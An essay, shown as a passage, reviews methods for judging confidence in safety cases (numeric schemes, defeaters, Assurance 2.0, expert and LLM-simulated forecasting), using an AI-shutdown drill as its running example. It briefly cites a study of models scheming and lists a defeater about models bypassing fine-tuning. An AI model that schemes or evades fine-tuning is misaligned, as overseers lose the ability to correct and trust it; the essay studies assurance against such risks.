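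This objection applies to some techniques more than others. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method uses elementary formulas for most steps, so the arithmetic would take little time. Assessors would still have to estimate their confidence in each assumption and piece of evidence, and nobody has shown that they can do this accurately.

### The evidence for the techniques

Only two of the 12 techniques came with any empirical study. In *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) ask assessors to rate each part of an argument in words. Assessors choose one of four decisions, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and one of six levels of confidence in that decision, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". The method converts the ratings to numbers, combines them, and converts the result back into words. Cyra and Górski had no evidence that the levels were evenly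 spaced, so they ran an experiment to find a better conversion.

According to Graydon and Holloway, the participants were 31 students in the last year of a Master's degree in information technology, who attended a two-hour lecture on the subject. Cyra and Górski divided them into three groups, each working on a different kind of argument step. Each student received five simple arguments with some ratings already filled in and rated the conclusion of each. Cyra and Górski then compared the students' ratings with the method's. They also checked how consistent each student was when rating the same conclusion again.

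A student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the kind of argument and the scale. The method's answer typically differed from a student's by 0.66 to 1.10 categories. (These are root-mean-square figures, a type of average that gives extra weight to large differences.) One category is the gap between "with high confidence" and "with very high confidence". The method therefore came about as close to a student's answer as the student's own second attempt did, which Graydon and Holloway call encouraging.

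They also found serious weaknesses. Cyra and Górski used the same student answers to set up the conversion and to test it. A method usually fits the answers that shaped it better than new ones, and Cyra and Górski did not mention setting any answers aside for testing. Experienced assessors might also judge differently from students, and real safety arguments are more complicated than the ones in the experiment.

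"Accuracy" here means agreement with the students. If people tend to misjudge arguments of this kind, a method that matches them will make the same mistakes. This is a problem for Cyra and Górski, who justified their method partly by saying that people are bad at complex inference from uncertain sources. They could reply that people judge single steps well and long chains badly, so a method can learn the steps from people and then combine them itself. That is quite plausible, but the experiment tested only single steps.

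The other study was a survey. Nair and colleagues built a tool that turns an assessor's answers to checklist questions about a piece of evidence into a level of confidence. One such question is whether the person who verified a list of hazards was independent of the person who wrote it. In 2014 they reported the opinions of nine practitioners, recruited by emailing people they knew and posting on LinkedIn, who had seen a presentation and a video of the tool. Six agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments.

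A later version of the survey had 21 participants. Four strongly agreed with the same statement, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, as survey participants often do. Even frank answers would be weak evidence, because the participants had seen how the tool worked but had no data on whether its results were correct.

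The 2014 report contains a mistake that such a survey would be unlikely to catch. Its worked example assigns none of the assessor's belief to the two lowest confidence categories, 9.9% to medium, 45.2% to high and 28.1% to very high, and leaves 16.8% as doubt. Nair and colleagues summarise this as medium confidence because they found the median of the five percentages. They should have found the category in the middle of the distribution, which is high. The error makes the evidence look weaker than the calculation implies, but with different inputs the same procedure could make it look stronger.

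Opinion is equally weak evidence against confidence numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few participants in surveys and interviews on assurance cases were enthusiastic about quantitative methods, and that some doubt a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". Practitioners' distrust may explain why developers rarely use these methods, but it doesn't show whether the results are accurate.

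### Three tests

Graydon and Holloway suggest three kinds of research that would provide better evidence. In one, researchers would test repeatability by giving a representative group of assessors the same argument and technique and comparing their results. If the assessors got very different figures, the technique would not be measuring confidence in the argument.

Researchers could also test whether a technique's result stays about the same when the argument changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Two competent engineers will write different arguments for the same system. For example, one might treat conventional cyberattacks as a single hazard while the other lists ten types of attack. If both arguments are acceptable and rest on the same evidence, the technique should give them similar confidence.

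With enough historical safety cases, researchers could also test prediction by checking whether systems that received lower confidence later had more accidents. This is the most valuable of the three tests, because a technique that always reported medium confidence would pass the other two. It is also the hardest, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. If the figures were accurate, a hundred safety cases rated at 99% confidence would contain about one false main claim, and a hundred rated at 95% would contain about five. Researchers would have to detect that small difference from accident records, even though a system with a false safety claim might run for years without an accident.

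As of late 2026, no technique appears to have passed any of these tests. Cyra and Górski's experiment comes closest to the first, but it measured how consistent students were without the method, not whether different people using it would reach the same result. There is some reason to expect that they wouldn't, because the 12 experts in the nuclear experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues disagreed sharply about a single safety function. Any technique that took its inputs from those experts would have given very different results depending on which of them it relied on.

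Newer work has focused on the counterexamples instead. Nešić and colleagues applied their method to the modified safety cases from the NASA study and got the results they expected. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method is not vulnerable to the counterexamples either. This is real progress, because Graydon and Holloway had themselves recommended the extreme cases as a starting point for judging new techniques. But the evidence is still limited, for much the same reason as in the student experiment. Someone who knows the counterexamples when designing a method can make sure it handles them, and the method may still fail on arguments that nobody has tried.

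Bloomfield and Rushby's defence also depends heavily on checking that the argument is sound before calculating confidence. Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, had blamed the earlier failures on techniques that treated a safety case as a collection of evidence and were "blind to the logical content of the argument". The soundness check, which Assurance 2.0 requires, prevents many of the absurd results, but it makes the assessment depend mostly on the reviewers' judgement. Two teams of reviewers might disagree about soundness too, so the test of repeatability applies to their judgement as much as to the number.

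## The case for judging confidence without numbers

Most of the assessment depends on reviewers' judgement, whether or not they calculate a figure. Some engineers therefore focus on the judgement itself. They write down the reasons to doubt each claim, what they did about them, and why any remaining doubt is acceptable. A reader can then see the basis for their confidence without being given a figure such as 90% or 95%.

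There are several ways to do this, and one claim from the running example is enough to show how they differ. The developer claims that removal of the AI system takes one day. The evidence is a drill in which, let us say, staff took the system offline in two hours. Suppose the developer has thought of six reasons to doubt the claim and has looked into them:

| Reason for doubt | What the developer found |
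|---|---|
| An earlier removal took more than a day | Company records show that none did |
| Some copies run on servers that staff cannot switch off | A check of all servers found no such copies |
| The drill log is wrong | The log matches the servers' own records |
| The drill used an older version of the system | Staff tested the current version |
| Staff had time to prepare for the drill | Confirmed: managers announced it a week ahead |
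| Staff or managers will hesitate in a real emergency | No evidence either way |

The developer has ruled out four doubts, confirmed one and left one open.

### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) proposed splitting a safety case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. Engineers had been mixing the two and adding material "just in case" it was relevant, which made the arguments long and hard to review.

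The two parts are connected at assurance claim points, which are marks on the diagram wherever the safety argument relies on something the reader might question. This could be a step from subclaims to a claim, background information such as a list of hazards, or a piece of evidence. For the removal claim, the mark goes on the link between the drill and the claim.

The developer then writes a confidence argument for that link, beginning with the evidence that the drill supports the claim. This would include the drill plan, the log and the record of which version staff tested. Next, the developer lists the assurance deficits, which is Hawkins and colleagues' term for gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. Here, nobody knows how staff would perform without a week's notice or in a real emergency.

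Finally, the developer has to show that the remaining gaps are too small to cause concern. Since the drill took only two hours, unprepared staff could take ten times as long and still finish within a day. That is a reasonable answer to the doubt about preparation but a poor one to the doubt about hesitation, because managers who don't want to withdraw a profitable product might not give the order at all. The developer now knows which evidence is missing, and might give the power to order a shutdown to somebody with no commercial interest in the product.

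A list of gaps also helps reviewers search for evidence against a claim. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of programmers who claim that a piece of code will always return a value but haven't checked it for infinite loops. A reviewer should ask how likely the missing check would be to find one.

The method's weak point is its final step, which has no rule for deciding when a gap is small enough. Two reviewers could read the same confidence argument and disagree about whether managers' reluctance matters, but they would know what they disagreed about, which they wouldn't learn from comparing two percentages. Hawkins and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to quantify confidence must first reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from. They don't object to numbers in principle, but they leave the quantification to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility".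 Graydon, one of the four authors, later co-wrote the NASA study.

According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a separate confidence argument in the assurance cases that companies submit to it. But a large safety case has many claim points, and writing an argument for every one may not be practical.

### Counting the doubts that remain

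In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein built on the idea of a confidence argument but made it consist entirely of doubts. They used Francis Bacon's principle that a hypothesis gains support as people eliminate the reasons it might be false. Their method became known as eliminative argumentation. In his 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough defined confidence as "absence of doubt".

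An engineer using the method looks for each kind of defeater in turn. For the removal claim, the engineer asks what would make the claim false (the first two rows of the table), what would make the evidence wrong (the next two), and how the evidence could be right without showing that the claim is true (the last two). The engineer then needs evidence or an argument to eliminate each defeater. Confidence is the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, so the removal claim, with four of its six eliminated, scores 4/6.

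The score of 4/6 counts the doubts the developer has eliminated and is not a probability of two-thirds. Simplifying it to 2/3 would suggest that only one doubt remained instead of two. A score of 0/6 would mean that the developer had not yet eliminated any doubts, not that the claim was false.

To score a higher claim, the engineer pools the doubts about all the claims beneath it and about the reasoning that connects them, counting duplicates once. Suppose detection scores 3/4, revision scores 2/5, and the developer has not yet ruled out delays between the stages, which adds 0/1. If none of these doubts are duplicates, the seven-day claim scores 5/10.

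Goodenough and colleagues use a program made of four blocks of code to explain why they prefer this to a probability. They assume each block has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing an error that every run of the block would reveal. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is already 99.6%. A test that successfully runs three of the blocks raises it to 99.9%, which looks like a small gain. They think the count's rise from 0/4 to 3/4 better explains why the test should make people more confident. It probably does, but the count leaves out how unlikely such errors were to begin with, which somebody deciding whether to run the program would also want to know.

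It also gives every doubt the same weight. If the developer had settled the two doubts about how staff behave but never checked the log or the version, the score would still be 4/6. If the developer thought of ten trivial doubts and answered them all, the score would rise to 14/16 without anyone learning more about what managers would do in an emergency. Some practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* noticed a similar problem. An engineer can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, so a case can gain eliminated defeaters without gaining any evidence.

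A more serious problem is that the score leaves out doubts nobody listed. A score of 6/6 would mean only that the developer had dealt with every listed doubt, and a careless developer who listed two doubts could reach a perfect score sooner than a careful one who listed twenty.

Goodenough and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2012. They wrote that the score should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and said they were working on it. They compared the problem of unlisted doubts to hazard analysis, in which engineers can't find every hazard but look for as many as is practicable. The comparison is fair for an established industry, where engineers can learn from decades of accidents, but developers of a new kind of AI system have much less experience to draw on.

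They also warned against comparing scores. The program in their example has only two possible paths, so listing doubts by path instead of by block would change the score for the same test from 3/4 to 1/2, though one doubt remains either way. A developer therefore can't use the scores to choose between a staff drill and an automatic shutdown.

Without the comparisons, most of the method's value is in the list of doubts. If a developer finds that a doubt is justified, Goodenough and colleagues allow only two responses, fixing the system or changing the claim. For the announced drill, the changed claim would be that removal takes one day if staff have a week to prepare. That claim would be useless in an emergency, and writing it down shows how little the drill established.

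BlackBerry QNX reports that it used Bayesian networks in six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, then switched to eliminative induction, the reasoning behind eliminative argumentation, for the system's 2018 certification. The company says the change seemed to make the case more honest, because engineers could question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. But auditors accepted both kinds of case, so the certificates don't show which approach was better at finding problems.

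### Requiring that no doubt could change the decision

Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby would say the removal claim fails, rather than treat 4/6 as a level of confidence in it. They require an argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its reviewers have considered the credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision.

For the removal claim, Bloomfield and Rushby would start by separating the measurement, that staff took the system offline in two hours, from the useful claim the developer wants to make, that removal takes one day. The step from one to the other needs its own justification. Reviewers should also ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. A drill with a week's notice would probably have gone well even if a real removal would take three days, so the result is weak evidence for the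 one-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby have formulas for this comparison, but they also accept an informal version in words.

The reviewers then attach each doubt to the part of the argument it challenges. While a doubt is open or confirmed, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The open question about hesitation therefore leaves the seven-day claim unsupported too. To restore that claim, the developer has to refute the doubt, change the argument or the system, or accept the doubt as residual.

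A residual doubt is acceptable only if its risk is below a threshold for concern. Small doubts can also add up. An automatic code checker may produce warnings that people have to clear by hand, and they could make a mistake each time. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Managers' reluctance to shut down a product could defeat the claim by itself, so it would not qualify as a residual doubt.

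Assurance 2.0 takes better account of how serious each doubt is than a count of answered doubts does, because one serious unanswered doubt is enough to fail a claim, however many trivial ones the developer has answered. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a claim deserves more confidence after it survives a challenge. In Assurance 2.0, a refuted doubt has no further effect on whether the argument is sound, so a developer can't improve the verdict by inventing easy objections. Engineers can still keep the refuted doubt in the safety case as a comment for later readers.

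Indefeasibility is also supposed to tell engineers when to stop looking for doubts, but they can only apply the rule by judging how likely it is that they have missed something. People can be confidently wrong about that, as the physicists who assessed the collider's safety were. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the standard is "very demanding" and recommend examining each case from several directions and actively searching for objections, so that developers don't just collect evidence for what they already believe. This should help, but they give no figures for how often reviewers who think they have considered everything are right. Supporters of numerical confidence face much the same question about experts who say they are 99% sure.

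A pass-or-fail verdict can't rank two claims that both pass, so Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities to rank them. Someone who wanted to avoid probabilities could instead compare the doubts each option leaves. If an automatic shutdown left some but not all of the doubts that a staff drill leaves, and no new ones, it would clearly have better support.

Usually, however, the lists of doubts will differ. The drill might leave a doubt about whether managers would act, while the automatic mechanism might leave a doubt about whether it works on every server. An engineer who has to decide which doubt is worse can do so in words, but must still judge how likely each problem is, and a rough probability would at least make that judgement visible.

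### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They sent 29 invitations through their own professional networks. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Nearly half had worked on cases for the car industry, and 13 were in North America. Two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript, then discussed their differences, and the results include only the labels both accepted.

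All 19 participants had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

Thirteen people had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. Some critics didn't trust the results, and some thought a few numbers could not represent everything in a safety case. One imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe "with 86% confidence" and then having to defend the mathematics. Another asked whom to believe if two assessors entered completely different numbers.

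Only two people had used a numerical method on a real system. One gave the sole positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. The thirteen critics were therefore mostly judging methods they had not tried in their work, though distrusting a method is a sensible reason not to try it on a critical system.

Participants had complaints about the alternatives too. Thirteen mentioned the extra work of assessing confidence, which can be considerable even without numbers if reviewers examine every step of an argument. Those who had used defeaters found it hard to know when to stop looking for them. Nine raised the problem of gaining confidence in the assessment method itself, whether numerical or not. One was uncomfortable with how much colleagues trusted peer review, the only method that everybody used.

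The most striking evidence in favour of defeaters comes from a participant whose organisation had already written a safety case for each of several product releases. The first time the team searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 new problems, around 12 of which were difficult to fix. This is one person's recollection, and a team might find new problems whenever it reviews old work afresh. Finding them was still a concrete benefit, and the safety of the product may have depended on it.

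Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generalise from a small sample recruited through their contacts. The questions were also open, so some participants may have forgotten to mention methods they had used. Only six said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 said they had used them to communicate with managers and others. The study is therefore better evidence of how engineers improve and explain safety cases than of how anyone decides whether to deploy a system.

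British professional guidance also encourages authors and reviewers to raise and answer objections. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a network of safety engineers and regulators, includes a paper on how doing so can add confidence to a case.

### The York critique of AI safety cases

Researchers at the University of York, where Hawkins and Kelly developed the confidence argument, have since turned to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues published their critique in July 2026, mostly about when developers should make a safety argument. They say less about how to judge confidence, but what they do say mostly favours reasoning in words.

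Feakins and colleagues regard qualitative argument as an accepted method among both safety engineers and AI researchers, and they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering "may struggle" with AI because its behaviour is so uncertain. Their example is formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has certain properties. Proving how a large neural network will behave is a different task from estimating how strongly a drill supports a claim, so the example isn't direct evidence against confidence figures. They also see value in developing industry standards for AI similar to safety integrity levels, which are numerical in other industries.

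Their own example of an AI safety argument uses assurance claim points to mark where a claim needs support from a statement about confidence. For the removal claim, the evidence they want from a system's whole life might include design decisions that made the system easy to switch off, a log of problems in earlier drills, and a record of who has the authority to order a shutdown. Together, this evidence would give a reader a much better basis for judging whether managers would act than one successful drill alone. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the organisation around a model matters more as the model becomes more capable, which is another reason to take the doubt about managers seriously.

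The critique is less helpful for deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept what is left as residual risk. However, that figure comes from tests. Before accepting the risk, the developer would also need a reason to believe that the model behaves the same way outside the tests, and a confidence argument should address this sort of gap.

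In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins argues that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools would. The process Hawkins describes focuses on risk and has developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. This is meant to prevent confirmation bias and to keep the safety case from becoming paperwork completed after the important decisions have been made.

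The three positions differ partly over facts that researchers could investigate. Supporters of numerical confidence think experts can estimate how likely a claim is to be true accurately enough to be useful. Graydon and Holloway want evidence of this before anyone relies on the results to approve a critical system, while engineers who prefer written reasoning doubt that the numbers add much to it. It is also unclear whether a calculation through a long argument is more accurate than a reviewer's judgment of the whole argument, and whether changing the calculation's inputs would reveal weak evidence that a search for defeaters would miss. The positions also differ on whether the people who make the final decision would choose better with a percentage or with a list of unresolved doubts. For AI, another open question is whether the available evidence can justify high confidence by any of these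 methods.

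## Where the input probabilities come from and how accurate they are

Bloomfield and Rushby's method needs a confidence figure for each assumption and piece of evidence, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to produce one. A developer can get these figures by counting test results, asking human experts, or asking language models to act as experts.

### Counting test results

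The simplest figure to take from a set of tests is the share that succeeded. But a system that passed 19 of 20 tests then gets the same 95% as one that passed 1,900 of 2,000, although the longer record is much stronger evidence. Subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning, keeps the amount of evidence visible. It uses three numbers that add up to one: belief that a claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the part that the evidence hasn't settled. After r successes and s failures, they are:

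belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a convention, equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A more cautious assessor could choose a larger number, which would make uncertainty fall more slowly as results came in. To turn the three numbers into a single probability, the assessor normally adds half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

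*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies these formulas to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The table compares this result with a sample about a hundredth of the size and with the single successful drill in the running example.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Single probability |
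|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,334 cones found, 106 missed | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.956 |
| 23 cones found, 1 missed | 0.885 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| One successful drill | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The smaller sample has almost the same success rate but nearly a hundred times the uncertainty. If the assessor knew nothing about the software beforehand, the full sample would imply a 95% probability that the software's true detection rate is between about 94.8% and 96.4%. For the smaller sample, the same range would be 80% to 99%. For the drill, the formulas sensibly leave the answer mostly uncertain, and the single probability of 0.667 depends more on the convention than on the evidence.

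The 0.956 is the share of cones the software found, not confidence in a safety claim. On the full sample, an assessor could be almost certain that the software finds at least 90% of cones and about 93% confident that it finds at least 95%, but should have almost no confidence that it finds at least 97%. The cone paper does not clearly separate the observed share from confidence, because it uses the counts directly as its opinion on a claim about the detector's performance.

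A larger problem is that the tests may not represent real use. If every test image showed a dry road in daylight, we would learn little from 2,440 cones about performance in rain at night, yet the formulas would still give an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers didn't know enough about the quality of their dataset, so they added uncertainty by hand. That is sensible, but the amount to add is a judgement that could easily matter more than the 2,440 results.

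The formulas also treat every result as independent evidence, so fifty pictures of the same row of cones count as much as pictures of fifty different roads. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that evidence often isn't independent in practice, because several measurements may rely on the same dataset or model.

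One remedy is to keep counting failures after release. The cone paper's method takes ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without a failure give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method uses these results to update the original figures, so that successes raise belief gradually and a failure lowers it at once. The researchers tried this only in a simulator, which has an exact record of where every cone is. On a real road, the developer would need another way to find out which cones the software missed.

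Many inputs to a safety case are not based on counts. For these, Herd and colleagues suggest asking experts to rate likelihood and confidence in words, then converting the ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their worked example, they assume a belief of 0.95 that each conclusion follows from its premises. That assumption is fine for an illustration, but in a real safety case an expert would have to justify the figure.

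### Asking human experts

Engineers have used formal procedures for collecting expert opinion since the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without consulting the others. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took years.

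The procedure leaves a record of who thought what and why, and gives quieter experts an equal chance to be heard, but it doesn't test whether any of them is good at estimating. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests this. Each expert answers the study's own questions and also a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For example, a study of food poisoning asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (200 had).

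For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is how plausible the expert's record would be if the stated ranges were right. If an expert's 90% ranges were accurate, the chance of seven or more true values out of ten falling outside them would be about nine in a million, so that record would score close to zero. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving enormous ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives more weight to experts with higher results, and usually gives no weight to those whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

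Experts' stated confidence is often unreliable. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions about their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy that only one in twenty would fail if their ranges were right.

Some experts did much better than others, and the differences don't seem to be luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If every expert had been equally good, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffles. Chance would have produced two or three such studies.

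It is harder to show that weighting experts by their scores improves the answers that matter, because analysts ask experts about quantities nobody can measure and so rarely learn the true values. So they use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set aside a fifth of the questions in each study for testing. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the enlarged set.

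Performance weighting's wins are on the combined score, and they come from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, it did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. An analyst who wants the most useful estimate may accept that trade-off, but someone assessing a safety case has more reason to hesitate, because a range that is too narrow can hide the possibility of serious harm.

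Earlier results were mixed. Robert Clemen found that performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and two later analyses by other researchers disagreed with each other. Colson and Cooke argue that the technique behind those results, which removes one question at a time, is biased against performance weighting. Cooke has a stake in the method's success, but the data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

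The weights can also change greatly with the choice of calibration questions. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of choosing the questions. Seven of those eight received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues therefore regard cross-validation as support for the method in general, not for the weights in a particular study.

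To use this method for the running example, an analyst would need calibration questions that resemble the decision to take an AI system offline. Questions about how long companies took to recall other faulty products might work. But an expert who knows a lot about car recalls may know little about how an AI company behaves when its main product is at stake, and the analyst has few past withdrawals of AI systems to ask about instead.

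### Expert estimates of AI risk

Researchers have begun to collect expert estimates of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure, a modified Delphi study with questions designed to reduce overconfidence. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements, and then gave estimates again. For each factor, they saw a test task and judged how much an AI capable of that task would add to the risk.

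The experts' answers still varied widely, especially for quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts per year and the damage per attack. Estimates of probabilities varied less, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed one, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. Estimates of 1% and 0.01% look close together on a scale from zero to one, but they differ by a factor of a hundred. The estimates also spread further apart as the test task became harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

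When experts' estimates differ widely, some of them must be wrong, but the only way to find out which is to wait for outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) about long-term risks from AI, nuclear war and other causes, along with some shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

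Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. If a safety case depends on a model's lack of ability, underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the expert will be too confident that it can't do harm. Averaging several experts' opinions wouldn't remove an error that most of them share.

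### Asking language models

Language models can estimate probabilities much faster and more cheaply than expert panels, and developers can repeat the process whenever the evidence changes. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, to simulate 50 experts with roles such as economist and policy analyst. Each simulated expert gave a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and then answered again, until the answers were close together or five rounds had passed. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds. This weighting would favour a stubborn expert over one who changed their answer in response to a good argument.

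Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions appeared on the site after the model's training data ended, and their answers had since become known. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the website's users, even though the users could have read months of more recent news.

Good calibration requires only that events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would have been useless for telling which events were likely. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the website's. That helps when the website's users are overconfident, but it doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

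Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to be sustained, meaning the doubt would turn out to be justified. They ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
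| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues interpret the small variation between runs as consistency. It does show that another team using the same model and instructions would probably get similar figures, which no one can promise with a human panel. Even individuals can be inconsistent, as the students in Cyra and Górski's experiment were when they rated the same argument twice. But all ten runs used the same model, so any mistaken assumption it had learned in training would affect every run. An average of 50 answers would also be fairly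 stable even if the answers were poor.

Seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of each other, so their order means little. A model that gave about a two-thirds chance to almost any reasonable-sounding worry would have produced much the same list. It is also unclear what outcome would prove the estimates right or wrong. Developers obviously have some incentive not to shut down a profitable system. It would be more useful to estimate the probability that a particular company would delay a shutdown by more than a day, which could be very different from 67%.

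Agreement between different models doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four leading models to forecast all 104 matches. They chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, yet none was more accurate than the betting market. Betting markets are hard to beat, so this doesn't mean the models were bad forecasters. But they had learned from much the same material and could look up the same news, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent experts.

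### What newer models can do

The best AI forecasters are now much more accurate than the system that Barrett and colleagues tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters at predicting real future events on that benchmark. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the human forecasts dated from 2024.

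Results from Metaculus are similar. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of the site's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a large panel of simulated experts isn't necessarily better than a small one chosen for its record.

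A developer today could therefore get much better forecasts than Barrett and colleagues did for any question with a clear answer and a date. Safety cases rarely depend on such questions. They often depend on what would happen under some condition, such as whether managers would take a model offline if a new kind of attack appeared. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems had improved since, but were still behind the best human forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether good calibration extends to vaguer, longer-term questions.

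Lorenz and Fritz have done the test closest to what a safety case needs. They simulated panels of five experts, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models from 2025. The panels predicted how well an AI agent would do on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Their predictions were typically within about five or six percentage points of the true success rate, while guessing the average of the other agents' results missed by 12 to 20 points.

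The panels got most of this accuracy from the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names, higher predictions tended to go with lower results on two of the three sets of tasks. Using the names is reasonable, because a well-informed person would also use a model's reputation to predict its score. But a developer writing a safety case for a new model has no such reputation to rely on. On one set of tasks, the largest errors came when the agent was better than all those the panel had seen, as a new frontier model often will be.

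The simulated experts also gave a range for each prediction, and the true value fell inside it only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat these ranges as calibrated. When Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts expressed less uncertainty, particularly about more capable AI, and predicted a smaller increase in risk. A developer who replaced a human panel with a simulated one might therefore get a more reassuring answer without better evidence.

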